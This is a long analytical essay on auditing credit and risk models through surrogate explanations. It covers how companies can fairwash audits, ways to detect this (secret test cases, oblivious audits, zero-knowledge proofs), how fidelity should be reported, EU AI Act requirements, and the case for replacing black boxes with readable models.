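Shamsabadi and colleagues advise setting the threshold just above the amount of understatement that honest errors make unavoidable. This is hard to apply because their formula gives that amount in points of parity gap, not divergence, and errors spread evenly across groups cause no divergence at all. It would be more practical to fit many ordinary surrogates of the same kind to the complainants' decisions and choose a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. This threshold would allow for the natural differences in fidelity between groups that Balagopalan and colleagues measured.

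Small samples can also cause false alarms. The COMPAS experiments used about 1,000 people as complainants. A real group may be much smaller, and the model probably refused most of its members. Suppose the group includes only 20 approved people from a minority, and an honest surrogate misses 10% of approvals in every demographic group. There is a 12% chance that the surrogate misses none of the 20, which makes one of the rates zero and can make the divergence infinite. Some of Shamsabadi and colleagues' runs produced infinite values for this reason. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this but doesn't make up for the missing data.

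The auditor also needs the decisions that people received. The company could supply decisions that agree with its summary, so letters or other records from the complainants are safer. Guessing people's groups from their names can also mislead the auditor, because wrong guesses mix the groups together and tend to lower the divergence.

The same decisions and labels can also be used to calculate the model's own parity gap among the complainants. Shamsabadi and colleagues reject simply comparing this gap with the surrogate's as a test for manipulation, because surrogates that haven't been manipulated also understate gaps. However, the model's gap is more relevant to the complaint than whether the surrogate was manipulated.

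### Evidence that the company does not control

A company knows its own decisions, so it can run FRAUD-Detect on a summary before submitting it. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove more generally that a company that knows everything an auditor will use to judge its answers can always give answers that seem both fair and honest, as long as such answers exist. They mainly study companies that give auditors different answers than they give ordinary users, but they point out that the result also applies to FRAUD-Detect.

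In their solution, the auditor collects cases with known correct outcomes and keeps them secret. The auditor then submits the cases and accuses the company of manipulation if its answers are wrong more often than the auditor would tolerate from an honest model. The chance of detection depends on the number of cases, this tolerance, and the distance from the correct outcomes to the nearest set of answers with no parity gap. Detection is certain if that distance is as large as the tolerance, but the method gives no protection if the correct outcomes themselves have no gap.

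Between these extremes, the published formula for the chance of detection subtracts a term it should add. With the sign corrected, if the distance to fair answers is a tenth of the tolerance, the chance is about 20% with 100 cases, 74% with 400 and 98% with 1,000. These figures assume that the honest model is equally likely to be anywhere within the tolerance. With hundreds of cases, almost all of that space lies near its outer edge, so the assumption implies that the honest model is nearly as inaccurate as the auditor allows. A more accurate model would leave the company more room to change answers unnoticed.

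The experiments were less encouraging than the formula. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues used census data to predict employment and photographs of celebrities to predict features such as smiling. They based the tolerance on the error rate of the best model they could train, and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew. In the other cases they highlight, a company could still hide some of the gap even in a large audit. Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a low tolerance. Reoffending is much harder to predict, and the COMPAS models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so this method would probably give a court less protection.

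Records of the model's real decisions are more informative than correct outcomes, because the model's real decisions can also be wrong. If the lender answered an auditor's queries with the income rule instead of its model, 3% of the answers would be false. With 50 randomly chosen decision letters, the auditor would have a 78% chance of finding at least one that contradicts the lender's answers. With just three letters sent to young part-time workers, the chance would be 94%.

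Outside records rarely match a company's data exactly. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, allow for some innocent mismatches. In their test on the Adult data, the auditor inferred gender from names, which was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor sent 750 queries, cross-checked 127 of them, and detected manipulation 70% of the time.

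With those numbers, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the auditor should accuse the company only if there are more than 12. By their formula, this rule would catch a company that altered 5% of its answers about half the time, and one that altered 10% more than 90% of the time. The auditor must get the 94.2% figure from an independent source, because a company that could inflate the expected number of mismatches could pass off its false answers as ordinary mismatches. When checking a surrogate, the auditor would also have to allow for how often the surrogate normally disagrees with the model.

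An auditor can also keep secret which cases it will check. A company that knows the cases can hide one percentage point of a parity gap by changing only two answers in an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the company label a much larger set of cases and commit to its answers. The auditor then reads a random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor reads, so the company cannot change only those answers.

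To detect false answers, the auditor includes a few cases whose real answers are already known. If the company alters a share s of its answers, and has a probability q of not recognising each known case, then k known cases give

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qs)^k

With 5% of answers altered and q = 0.8, five known cases give an 18% chance of detection and 50 give 87%.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how hiding the sample would affect detection in credit-card default, COMPAS and hate-speech data, assuming the company wanted to conceal half its parity gap. Hiding it often made detection about twice as likely. Detection was most likely for race on COMPAS, where the gap was largest. On the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 known cases.

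The doubling is only an estimate. Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives a number of changes that would be enough for a company to pass with high probability, but it does not prove that the company needs that many. A company willing to take a greater risk of failing could change fewer answers.

### Cherry-picked explanations

A company can answer every query truthfully and still show the auditor only its most flattering explanation. Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect this in explanations of what would have reversed a single decision. In their simulation on the Adult data, the provider claimed to have given each person the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status.

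The auditor had the code and could generate the same set of explanations. The first 10 people's explanations were all consistent with the provider's claim, but eight of the first 100 people should have received a different explanation under the stated rule. When the provider instead claimed to choose the explanation closest to each person's data, checking 10 people was enough to detect the selection. Manipulation is therefore harder to detect when the stated rule produces many ties.

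Detection is harder if the auditor does not know the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the explanations that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. Ordinary variation between runs can therefore hide the effect of selection, or even make the selected explanations look better.

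An auditor has less to work with when checking a global surrogate, because there is only one summary instead of hundreds of local explanations. An auditor with full access can rerun the stated procedure to see whether it produces the same summary. A match shows that the procedure could have produced the summary, but the company may also have tried other procedures.

Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices through shared standards for each field and random seeds declared in advance. For a surrogate, a regulator could prescribe the data, the type of model, the size limit and the fitting algorithm. This would leave the provider few choices, but the summary could still mislead by accident, as the income rule does.

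### Cryptographic proof

Companies that keep their models secret will not let an auditor rerun the procedure. With a zero-knowledge proof, however, a company can prove that it ran a calculation correctly on secret data without revealing that data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LIME, the local explanation method.

The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but prevents the company from changing them later. When a customer submits an application, the company returns a decision, an explanation and a proof. The customer also supplies a random number, which the company must combine with one of its own to generate the inputs LIME uses. This prevents the company from picking inputs that give a convenient explanation.

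A valid proof guarantees that the explanation and the decision in the reply both came from the committed model, and that the company followed the agreed algorithm. The customer should still check that the company acted on that decision. The proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decision and explanation already do.

The calculations are practical for small models. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. Each proof was about 13 kilobytes. Inside the proof, the program verifies that the solution to LIME's fitting problem is close to the best possible one, which takes less computation than solving the problem again. A variant that first searches for a nearby input with the opposite decision took almost five minutes.

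A similar proof could establish a global surrogate's fidelity, although Yadav and colleagues did not test this. The company would commit to its model and a dataset, then prove how often the model and the surrogate agree. *ExpProof* runs the model on 300 inputs for each explanation, so a proof over 1,000 applicants should be feasible for models of this size. The proof would prevent the company from inventing a fidelity score or calculating it on a different model, but the company could still choose a flattering surrogate. The lender, for example, could truthfully prove that its income rule has 97% fidelity.

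Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Ruling this out would require a further proof about how the company trained the model. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), when several auditors pool their results, a proof can show that the calculation is correct but not that each auditor's figures reflect the model's real answers. An auditor working with the company could therefore submit false figures without invalidating the proof.

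## How fidelity should be reported

A lender can publish a fidelity of 97%, and even prove that the figure is correct, without disclosing that its summary is wrong about most young part-time applicants. Whoever calculated the figure already has the outputs of both the model and the summary for every applicant, so breaking the figure down by group takes little extra work and shows where the errors fall.

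### What researchers usually measure

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in the 362 publications they reviewed into 41 kinds and counted the works that introduced or adapted each one. For surrogates, 34 works proposed ways to compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's, using agreement, squared error and similar scores. Only three compared what the two models rely on, for example by checking whether the same features were most important in both. Across all types of explanation, 51 works measured size, 11 measured whether repeated runs give the same explanation, and eight measured the share of inputs covered.

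None of the 41 kinds compares fidelity between groups of people, although measured gaps between groups can be large. The closest is a variant that calculates fidelity separately for each output when one output is rare.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a clear threshold for a good score, so they advise comparing an explanation with a naive or random one. They also warn that a score is a weaker check if the fitting algorithm has already maximised it. Testing on held-out data only partly solves this, as the income rule's 97% score on new applicants shows.

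### Scores that allow for easy agreement

A summary can agree with a model often just because the model nearly always gives the same output. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the summary with a simple reference, such as always giving the most common output. Burger defines the version for explanations, Target-Model Skill, as

skill = 1 − D(g, b) ÷ D(r, b)

where g is the surrogate, b the black box, r the reference, and D the average disagreement on the same inputs. Burger measures disagreement as the squared difference between predicted probabilities, but the formula also works with the share of cases on which two outputs differ. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, zero means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the reference.

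Always approving matches the lender's model on 57% of applicants, and the income rule matches it on 97%, so the rule's skill is (0.97 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or 0.93. In the intensive-care data that Balagopalan and colleagues used, one model predicted survival for 96% of patients. A surrogate that agreed with that model 97% of the time would have a skill of only 0.25.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, uses chance agreement as its reference. Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its overall approval rate but approved applicants at random. The lender's model approves 57% of applicants and the income rule 60%, so chance agreement is 0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.40 = 0.514.

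| Score | Formula | Income rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of cases with the same output | 0.97 |
| Skill against always approving | (agreement − reference's agreement) ÷ (1 − reference's agreement) | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.94 |
| R², counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0 | 1 − squared error ÷ squared error of always guessing the average | 0.88 |

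R² is also a skill score, with the black box's average output as the reference. It is lower here because that reference is harder to beat. Always guessing 0.57 gives a squared error of 0.245, while the other reference is wrong 43% of the time.

These scores can differ much more when one output is rare. In the intensive-care example, kappa would be 0.61 if the surrogate's errors were split evenly between missed deaths and false alarms, and 0.39 if they were all missed deaths. Skill would be 0.25 in both cases. The analyst should therefore publish four counts: how often both models predict yes, how often both predict no, and how often each predicts yes when the other predicts no. Readers can then calculate whichever score they prefer.

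The choice of reference also affects what a skill score means. An auditor who expects any lender to favour higher incomes could use the income rule as the reference. The lender's summary would then have a skill of 0, because it adds nothing to what the auditor already assumed. A summary that included the exception would have a skill of 1.

A skill score is still an average, so it can hide the same errors as fidelity. Burger showed this with local surrogates on toy data. A neural network classified points with two features, and Burger picked 50 inputs where it was almost undecided. Around each, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's answers on 3,000 nearby inputs and tested it on another 4,500. Skill was measured against a reference that always gave the network's average output on the fitting inputs. Average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the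 input the surrogate was meant to explain.

Only 4.3% of the test inputs lay that close, which is about the same as the share of young part-time workers among the lender's applicants. The exact scores do not apply to global surrogates, but the income rule also scores well because each group counts in proportion to its size. Burger recommends reporting agreement in each relevant region and sets no universal threshold, because the acceptable error depends on what the explanation is for.

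### Fidelity and accuracy side by side

A high fidelity score can mislead readers about how well a surrogate predicts real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate of a neural network had a fidelity of 0.92, measured by R², but predicted the real costs with an R² of only 0.67. The network itself reached 0.87. A linear formula trained directly on the data reached 0.78, so it was a better choice than the surrogate for someone who wanted a simple way to predict costs.

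This difference is oddly large, because a linear surrogate of a good network should be about as accurate as a linear formula trained directly on the same data. If both formulas were the best linear fits to the data used for scoring, a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Either the network missed an unusually simple pattern, or some difference in fitting or testing favoured the direct formula.

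In a second test, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear surrogate on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest tenth. But its typical error in predicting prices was 38% larger than the network's in the middle range and 9% smaller in the richest areas. In the poorest tenth, the surrogate's fidelity fell to 0.29.

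Anyone who offers a surrogate for predicting outcomes should therefore report the accuracy of the surrogate, the black box, and an equally simple model trained on the data. The lender can leave these figures out if readers will use the summary only to understand its decisions, not to predict who will repay.

### The lender's fidelity report

The table applies this to the income rule, written as two rules: approve at 40,000 or more, refuse below.

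| Item | Lender's entry | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 real applications, not used for fitting; final decisions compared | Memorised cases or unrealistic test inputs |
| Agreement | 970 of 1,000 (97%); always approving scores 57%; skill 0.93 | A high score that comes from one common output |
| Results by output | Matches 570 of 570 approvals and 400 of 430 refusals (93%) | Errors that mostly go in one direction |
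| Results by group | Matches 20 of 50 young part-time workers (40%) and all 950 others | Errors concentrated on a few people |
| Coverage | 100% by the two rules; nothing left to a default | Agreement on cases that the summary does not describe |
| Parity gap, young part-time workers and everyone else | Model 60 points; summary 0 | A summary that looks fairer than the model |
| Fidelity by size | No split 57%; one split 97%; two splits 97%; three splits 100% | An exception left out to save space |
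| Refitting | Income should be the first split every time | Rules that depend on the sample |
| Disagreements | 30, all wrong approvals of young part-time workers with good incomes | An exception that nobody thought to look for |
| Selection | Chosen by the lender; another summary also scored 97% | A summary chosen because it flatters the model |

The lender should state where and when the applications came from, because the fidelity score applies only to similar applicants. With 1,000 applicants, the 95% interval for fidelity runs from about 96% to 98%. If the analyst invented the inputs, the lender should also report how many break known constraints. In Burger's test with five census features, most of the invented inputs did.

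The lender should also state whether it compared predicted probabilities or final decisions. As Burger points out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a "yes" if the cut-off is 0.5. A summary could therefore match every decision without showing which applicants the model nearly refused.

Results by group should include counts, because percentages for small groups are uncertain. The counts should separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals, so that an auditor can use them in the divergence test for manipulation. Kappa is useless for the lender's young part-time workers because the model refuses all of them, so kappa would be zero even if the summary matched 49 of the 50 decisions.

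If the lender published only the approval rule, with refusal as the default, the rule would be correct for 95% of the applicants it covers, and the default would be correct for all the others. Reporting fidelity separately for covered and default cases would show that the published rule is less reliable than the default. One work in Dembinsky and colleagues' review also counts how many of the possible outputs appear in the rules. Here the count would be one out of two, since no rule describes a refusal.

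The parity gaps for the model and the summary have to come from the same applicants and appear side by side. A lender that compared only applicants under 25 with older ones would understate the problem, so the groups should include combinations of attributes where there are enough applicants.

The row on size needs to include trees with more than two splits, because a reader who saw only the plateau at 97% might conclude that a longer summary would add nothing. If even the largest readable tree scored badly, readers could see from the same row that the model may have no good short summary of that kind.

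Refitting shows whether the rules depend on the particular sample. In another of Burger's experiments, local surrogates explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in census data. When Burger refitted the surrogates to a fresh sample drawn in the same way, their average error on other people stayed the same to five decimal places, but the most influential feature changed for 8% of the 250 people. With LIME's default sampling, the most influential feature differed from the original for 90% of them, and the error was more than twice as large.

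The lender's summary should pass this check easily, because income separates approvals from refusals far better than any other single feature. But every refitted one-split tree would also leave out the exception. Stability is therefore evidence that the income rule is not an accident of sampling, but it doesn't show whether the rule is complete.

A list of disagreements is probably the most useful item for finding a problem nobody suspects. All 30 of the lender's disagreements involve applicants under 25 who work part-time, a combination only 5% of applicants have. A reader shown any ten of them would notice the pattern without having thought of age or working hours beforehand. If privacy rules prevent the lender from publishing real records, it could describe what the disagreements have in common, for instance by fitting a small decision tree that predicts where the summary will be wrong.

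The lender should also disclose who chose the summary, by what criterion, and how many others they tried. The other summary with 97% fidelity, which wrongly approves 30 older applicants instead, makes the lender look less fair than it is. Publishing the range of gaps across equally faithful summaries would warn readers not to rely on any one of them. A dishonest company could still understate how many summaries it had tried, so this item is harder to verify than the others.

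Even a complete set of entries may not reveal feature substitution, since the student-account summary would score 100% for every output and group. The analyst has to change one feature at a time and compare the outputs again to detect it. If the 30 young part-time workers with good incomes closed their student accounts, the summary would predict approval for all of them but the model would still refuse them, so agreement in that test would be zero.

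### What official texts require

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, the US national standards agency, includes a principle of "explanation accuracy", which is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can be right and its explanation wrong.

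Phillips and colleagues describe explanation accuracy as closely related to fidelity, which researchers can measure by treating the system's output as the truth. But they also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's finding that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead, and they describe fairwashing as another risk. A high fidelity score is therefore not enough to satisfy their principle of explanation accuracy.

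However, the principles deliberately leave the choice of metric open. They allow a simple explanation for a general audience to omit details that an expert would need. The lender could argue that its income rule is such an explanation, and the principles set no minimum score for judging that claim. They are proposals for systems meant to be explainable, and they create no legal duties.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates a legal right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

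This right concerns one person's decision, so a global summary may not satisfy it. Suppose the lender refuses a 23-year-old part-time worker who earns 45,000. The income rule predicts that the model will approve this person, so it cannot explain the refusal, even if its overall fidelity is high. Article 86 does not mention fidelity scores.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and complicated the current status of the right. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected, so the delay covers models like the lender's.

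Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that dates the amendment does not address stay the same. The right appears to have applied since August. But the rules that classify credit models as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, which does not yet apply to them. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover until December 2027, and it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

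Article 13, whose transparency requirement Rao questioned, is in the postponed sections. It also requires providers to describe, where appropriate, how a system performs for the groups of people it is meant for. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring results by group, but it covers only the system's own performance, and a surrogate could be unfaithful for a group that the system serves well.

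Technical standards could eventually specify the details. Under the Act, a high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirement that standard covers. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management for AI providers. The others are still in development after two missed deadlines.

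Researchers have drawn up fuller lists. The checklist in *Context-Adaptive Inference* includes the data, the surrogate's type and settings, measures of faithfulness and robustness, variation across random seeds and small input changes, computing limits, and known failures. For global surrogates, the paper also recommends flagging regions where the summary is unreliable. Together, these items cover the lender's entries on data and refitting and part of the entry on disagreements, but they are non-binding advice to researchers.

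No known standard requires the remaining entries for a surrogate: a trivial baseline, fidelity for each group, the two parity gaps side by side, scores at several sizes, or the number of summaries considered. If the lender published only its 97% fidelity figure, it would fall short of the researchers' checklist but would not breach any reporting requirement in NIST's principles or the AI Act, because neither specifies how to report fidelity.

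## Whether to summarise the model, replace it or test it directly

Even with a full fidelity report, the lender would still be using one model and describing it with another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should instead make important decisions with models that people can read. Rudin reasons that a summary that is always right would make the black box unnecessary, and that nobody can trust one that is sometimes wrong. She adds that readable models often predict as well as complex ones on tabular data, which consists of records with meaningful columns such as age and income. If that is true of the lender's data, it could switch to a readable model with little loss of accuracy and would no longer need a summary.

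### Perfect and imperfect summaries

Rudin says that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity, because a perfect one would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. Perfect summaries sometimes exist. For example, a tree with three splits reproduces the lender's model exactly. But as Rudin's argument implies, the lender could then replace the model with the tree.

Replacing the model with its summary only works if the two agree on every input the lender might receive. The student-account summary also matched the model on all 1,000 applicants, but a lender that adopted it would start approving young part-time workers who closed their accounts. Only the lender can make the switch, but a regulator who worked out the exact tree would still have learned something important about a model that the lender continued to use.

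Rudin argues against imperfect summaries with the example of one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. The summary is wrong in a tenth of cases, and readers who can't tell which ones can't trust the summary or the black box. But someone who has received a decision can check that decision against the summary. The 30 young part-time workers with good incomes would see immediately that the income rule does not explain their refusals.

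The other 20 young part-time workers, who earn less than 40,000, are in a worse position. The income rule correctly predicts that the lender will refuse them, but it wrongly implies that a higher income would get them a loan. The rule matches 970 decisions but misleads 50 people, so Rudin's objection is stronger here than it seems from the fidelity score.

The objection is weaker for questions about averages. Suppose a summary matches the model's decisions for 98% of men and 97% of women, and shows a 20-point gap in their approval rates. The model's own gap must then be between 15 and 25 points, whichever cases the summary gets wrong. A poor summary also doesn't prove that the black box is bad, since its owner can still compare its predictions with real outcomes. Rudin's more modest suggestion is to call surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

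### How well readable models predict

One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules had similar error rates on the Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A shorter form is also less likely to contain typing mistakes. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

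However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes its secret formula is fairly simple, so matching it does not prove that simple models can match the best complex ones. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) provide a better comparison in *Distill-and-Compare*, using AUROC to measure how well each model ranked people by risk. For reoffending, a linear model scored 0.73, an additive model with a curve for each feature 0.74, and a random forest 0.73. For loan defaults, the scores were 0.69, 0.69 and 0.68.

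Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost equally well. If it contains many different models, some of them are probably readable, but this is not guaranteed. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that complex models can be more accurate when the pattern is complex and there are enough data to learn it.

Complex models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) built a public benchmark for tabular data from 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 candidates. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent leaderboard with 99 entries, five of which appear below. Elo ratings measure how often one model beats another, and a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The last column uses a measure defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026), which is how much lower the best entry's error was than the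 model's, as a share of the model's error, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Readable? | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, many small trees added together | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model | Mostly | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest with default settings | No | 1,000 | 28.0% |
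| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

LightGBM, the EBM and the linear model were all tuned, and each entry combines several versions of the model. The averages imply that the error of LightGBM, the kind of black box Rudin had in mind, was only about 4% lower than the EBM's. Kumo-Tabular's error was about 17% lower than the EBM's. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on a large collection of tables that can predict outcomes in a new one without further training. Based on their Elo ratings, it should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets.

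Rudin's claim has therefore held up well against older black boxes but less well against the newest. The benchmark may also leave out some of the decisions Rudin cares about most, because Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets with obvious ethical concerns.

Averages also hide datasets that suit simple models. In Cheng and colleagues' results for the 98 classification datasets of another benchmark, BeyondArena, tuned linear models had a slightly worse average rank than tuned random forests. But the linear models scored better on a measure that gives more weight to top places, so they must have done very well on some datasets.

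Other recent findings are similarly mixed. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and formulas found by automated search were best at predicting numbers, while linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, most methods performed about equally well, including trees with at most six levels. Billa and colleagues also describe Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, as strong evidence against a general trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its neural network, designed to be readable, matched the black-box method XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly behind on three.

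It is debatable how readable the best of these models are. An EBM has a chart for each feature, and often more for pairs of features. A reader can check how it treats age but could not easily work out a prediction by hand. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last layer of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The changed model was about as accurate as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Readers can see which past cases counted towards a prediction, but an opaque network still determines which cases are similar.

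Benchmarks with fixed data may also underrate readable models. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped the team correct errors in the data and build better features, and the most accurate models they found were simple.

### When outsiders cannot replace the model

ProPublica could not have replaced COMPAS, and a rejected applicant cannot replace a lender's model, nor would a new model explain past refusals. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Rudin admits that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful applications.

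A model that is hard to summarise can still be easy to replace with a simpler one. None of the surrogates that Tan and colleagues fitted to COMPAS had a typical error below about 2 points on its 10-point scale, yet three rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Both results are possible because two models can be equally accurate while disagreeing about many people. A surrogate's low fidelity is therefore no evidence that the owner needs a black box.

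A company that switches to a readable model may still not let outsiders read it. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, designed a way for a lender to keep its rules secret and still give each refused applicant a true reason. They call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of at least one rule that led to the refusal. The lender may add other conditions that the applicant meets. If the rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the lender can tell a 19-year-old that it refuses people with incomes below 5,000 who are 20 or younger. That is true, but it hides that the lender also refuses older people with the same income, so the applicant may wrongly conclude that age mattered.

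Under this definition, the lender in the running example would have to reveal its exception to the 30 young part-time workers with good incomes, mentioning both age and part-time work, because no other rule refuses them. But it could tell the 20 with low incomes only about the income rule. Zhong and colleagues say each explanation should come with a notice that there may be other reasons.

On three credit datasets, their explanations applied only to people the model had refused, as the definition guarantees. Explanations from LIME, the local method, wrongly covered between 3% and 20% of the people the model had not refused. However, an auditor could not calculate a parity gap from a few partial explanations, because they leave most of the model undescribed.

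### Testing decisions directly

An auditor who has the model's decisions and each person's group can compare approval rates to find out whether the model treats groups differently. For the lender, this comparison reveals the 60-point gap that the income rule hides. If the decisions are genuine, the company cannot improve this result by choosing a different summary.

But approval rates do not show what causes a gap. An auditor who compared only age groups would not learn that the model treats full-time workers under 25 like everyone else.

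The auditor can find the cause by changing one feature and holding the others fixed. The same test can expose the student-account summary. Suppose the auditor resubmits the 30 refused applications from young part-time workers with good incomes, changing only each applicant's age, to 30. If the model now approves them all, it must use age.

A change that makes no difference is harder to interpret. Raising the age of the 20 young part-time workers with low incomes would not get them a loan, because their incomes would still be too low. Changing an applicant's gender would not affect the decision of a model that uses university as a proxy for gender. Some changes also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

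As Tan and colleagues point out, such tests require querying or retraining the model, and companies often do not allow unrestricted access. Auditors also tend to test only one or two protected features chosen in advance, whereas the 37 features in the bail records form 666 pairs. An imperfect surrogate can help auditors choose which features to test. A list of the income rule's errors would direct the auditor to age and part-time work, and changing each would then confirm that the model uses both.

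### Comparing scores with real outcomes

Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for auditors who cannot query a black-box model but have its past scores and the real outcomes. The auditor first rescales the scores, if necessary, so that they rise in line with the outcomes, and then trains two additive models on the same people and features. One, the surrogate, predicts the scores, and the other predicts the outcomes. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's shows where the black box assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

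Tan and colleagues first tried the surrogate on models whose workings they partly knew. One was a formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the surrogate recovered these weights and gave the other features none. Another was the Chicago police's risk score. The police had released 16 features and said which eight the score used. The surrogate gave weight only to those eight, which did not include race or sex.

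These results show that a surrogate can identify the right features if the data separate them well enough. Tan and colleagues also deliberately let the surrogate use protected features. In Chicago, the surrogate could have used race but did not, which is much better evidence that the model does not use race than a summary that had to leave race out.

On COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of previous offences. But the surrogate assigned higher risk to African Americans and women, and lower risk to white defendants and men, than the outcomes supported. In data from the lender Lending Club, having a mortgage raised the risk of default sharply in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, but raised the company's risk scores much less. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its model.

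Features missing from the data are one possible cause of these differences. Tan and colleagues reasoned that if the black box uses a missing feature that also helps predict outcomes, both additive models should make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The race difference on COMPAS may therefore come from missing questionnaire answers, a problem that also affected ProPublica's regression. The test would not detect a missing feature that does not help predict outcomes, even if the black box used it to discriminate.

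Real outcomes are also an imperfect standard. Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have biased the records of reoffending. Lenders have no repayment outcomes for the people they refused. The lender in the example has refused every young part-time worker, so it cannot tell from its own records whether they would have repaid.

### Where a surrogate is adequate

A surrogate is adequate for raising suspicions that someone will then test. It can help a data scientist find out whether a complex model has learned a simple rule, or help an auditor decide which features to change. It can also describe how a model handles most cases in a known population, as long as readers learn which cases are the exceptions.

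A surrogate is not adequate for telling applicants why a lender refused them or what they should change. The lender has to consult the model's actual rules or test changes to the application in question instead. A surrogate also can't be used to show that a model ignores age, which requires inspecting the model or testing it with applicants' ages changed. An auditor who wants to establish that a model approves two groups at similar rates should use the model's actual decisions.

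Rudin's advice applies most clearly to an organisation choosing a model for its own use. A lender should train a readable model on repayment data before it deploys a black box, and should use the black box only if the gain in accuracy justifies decisions that are harder to check. The lender would not need a fidelity score for a readable model, but it would still need to compare outcomes between groups, because a readable model can be just as unfair. If the lender replaced its model with the three-split tree, everyone could see the rule about young part-time workers, but the lender would still refuse them all.
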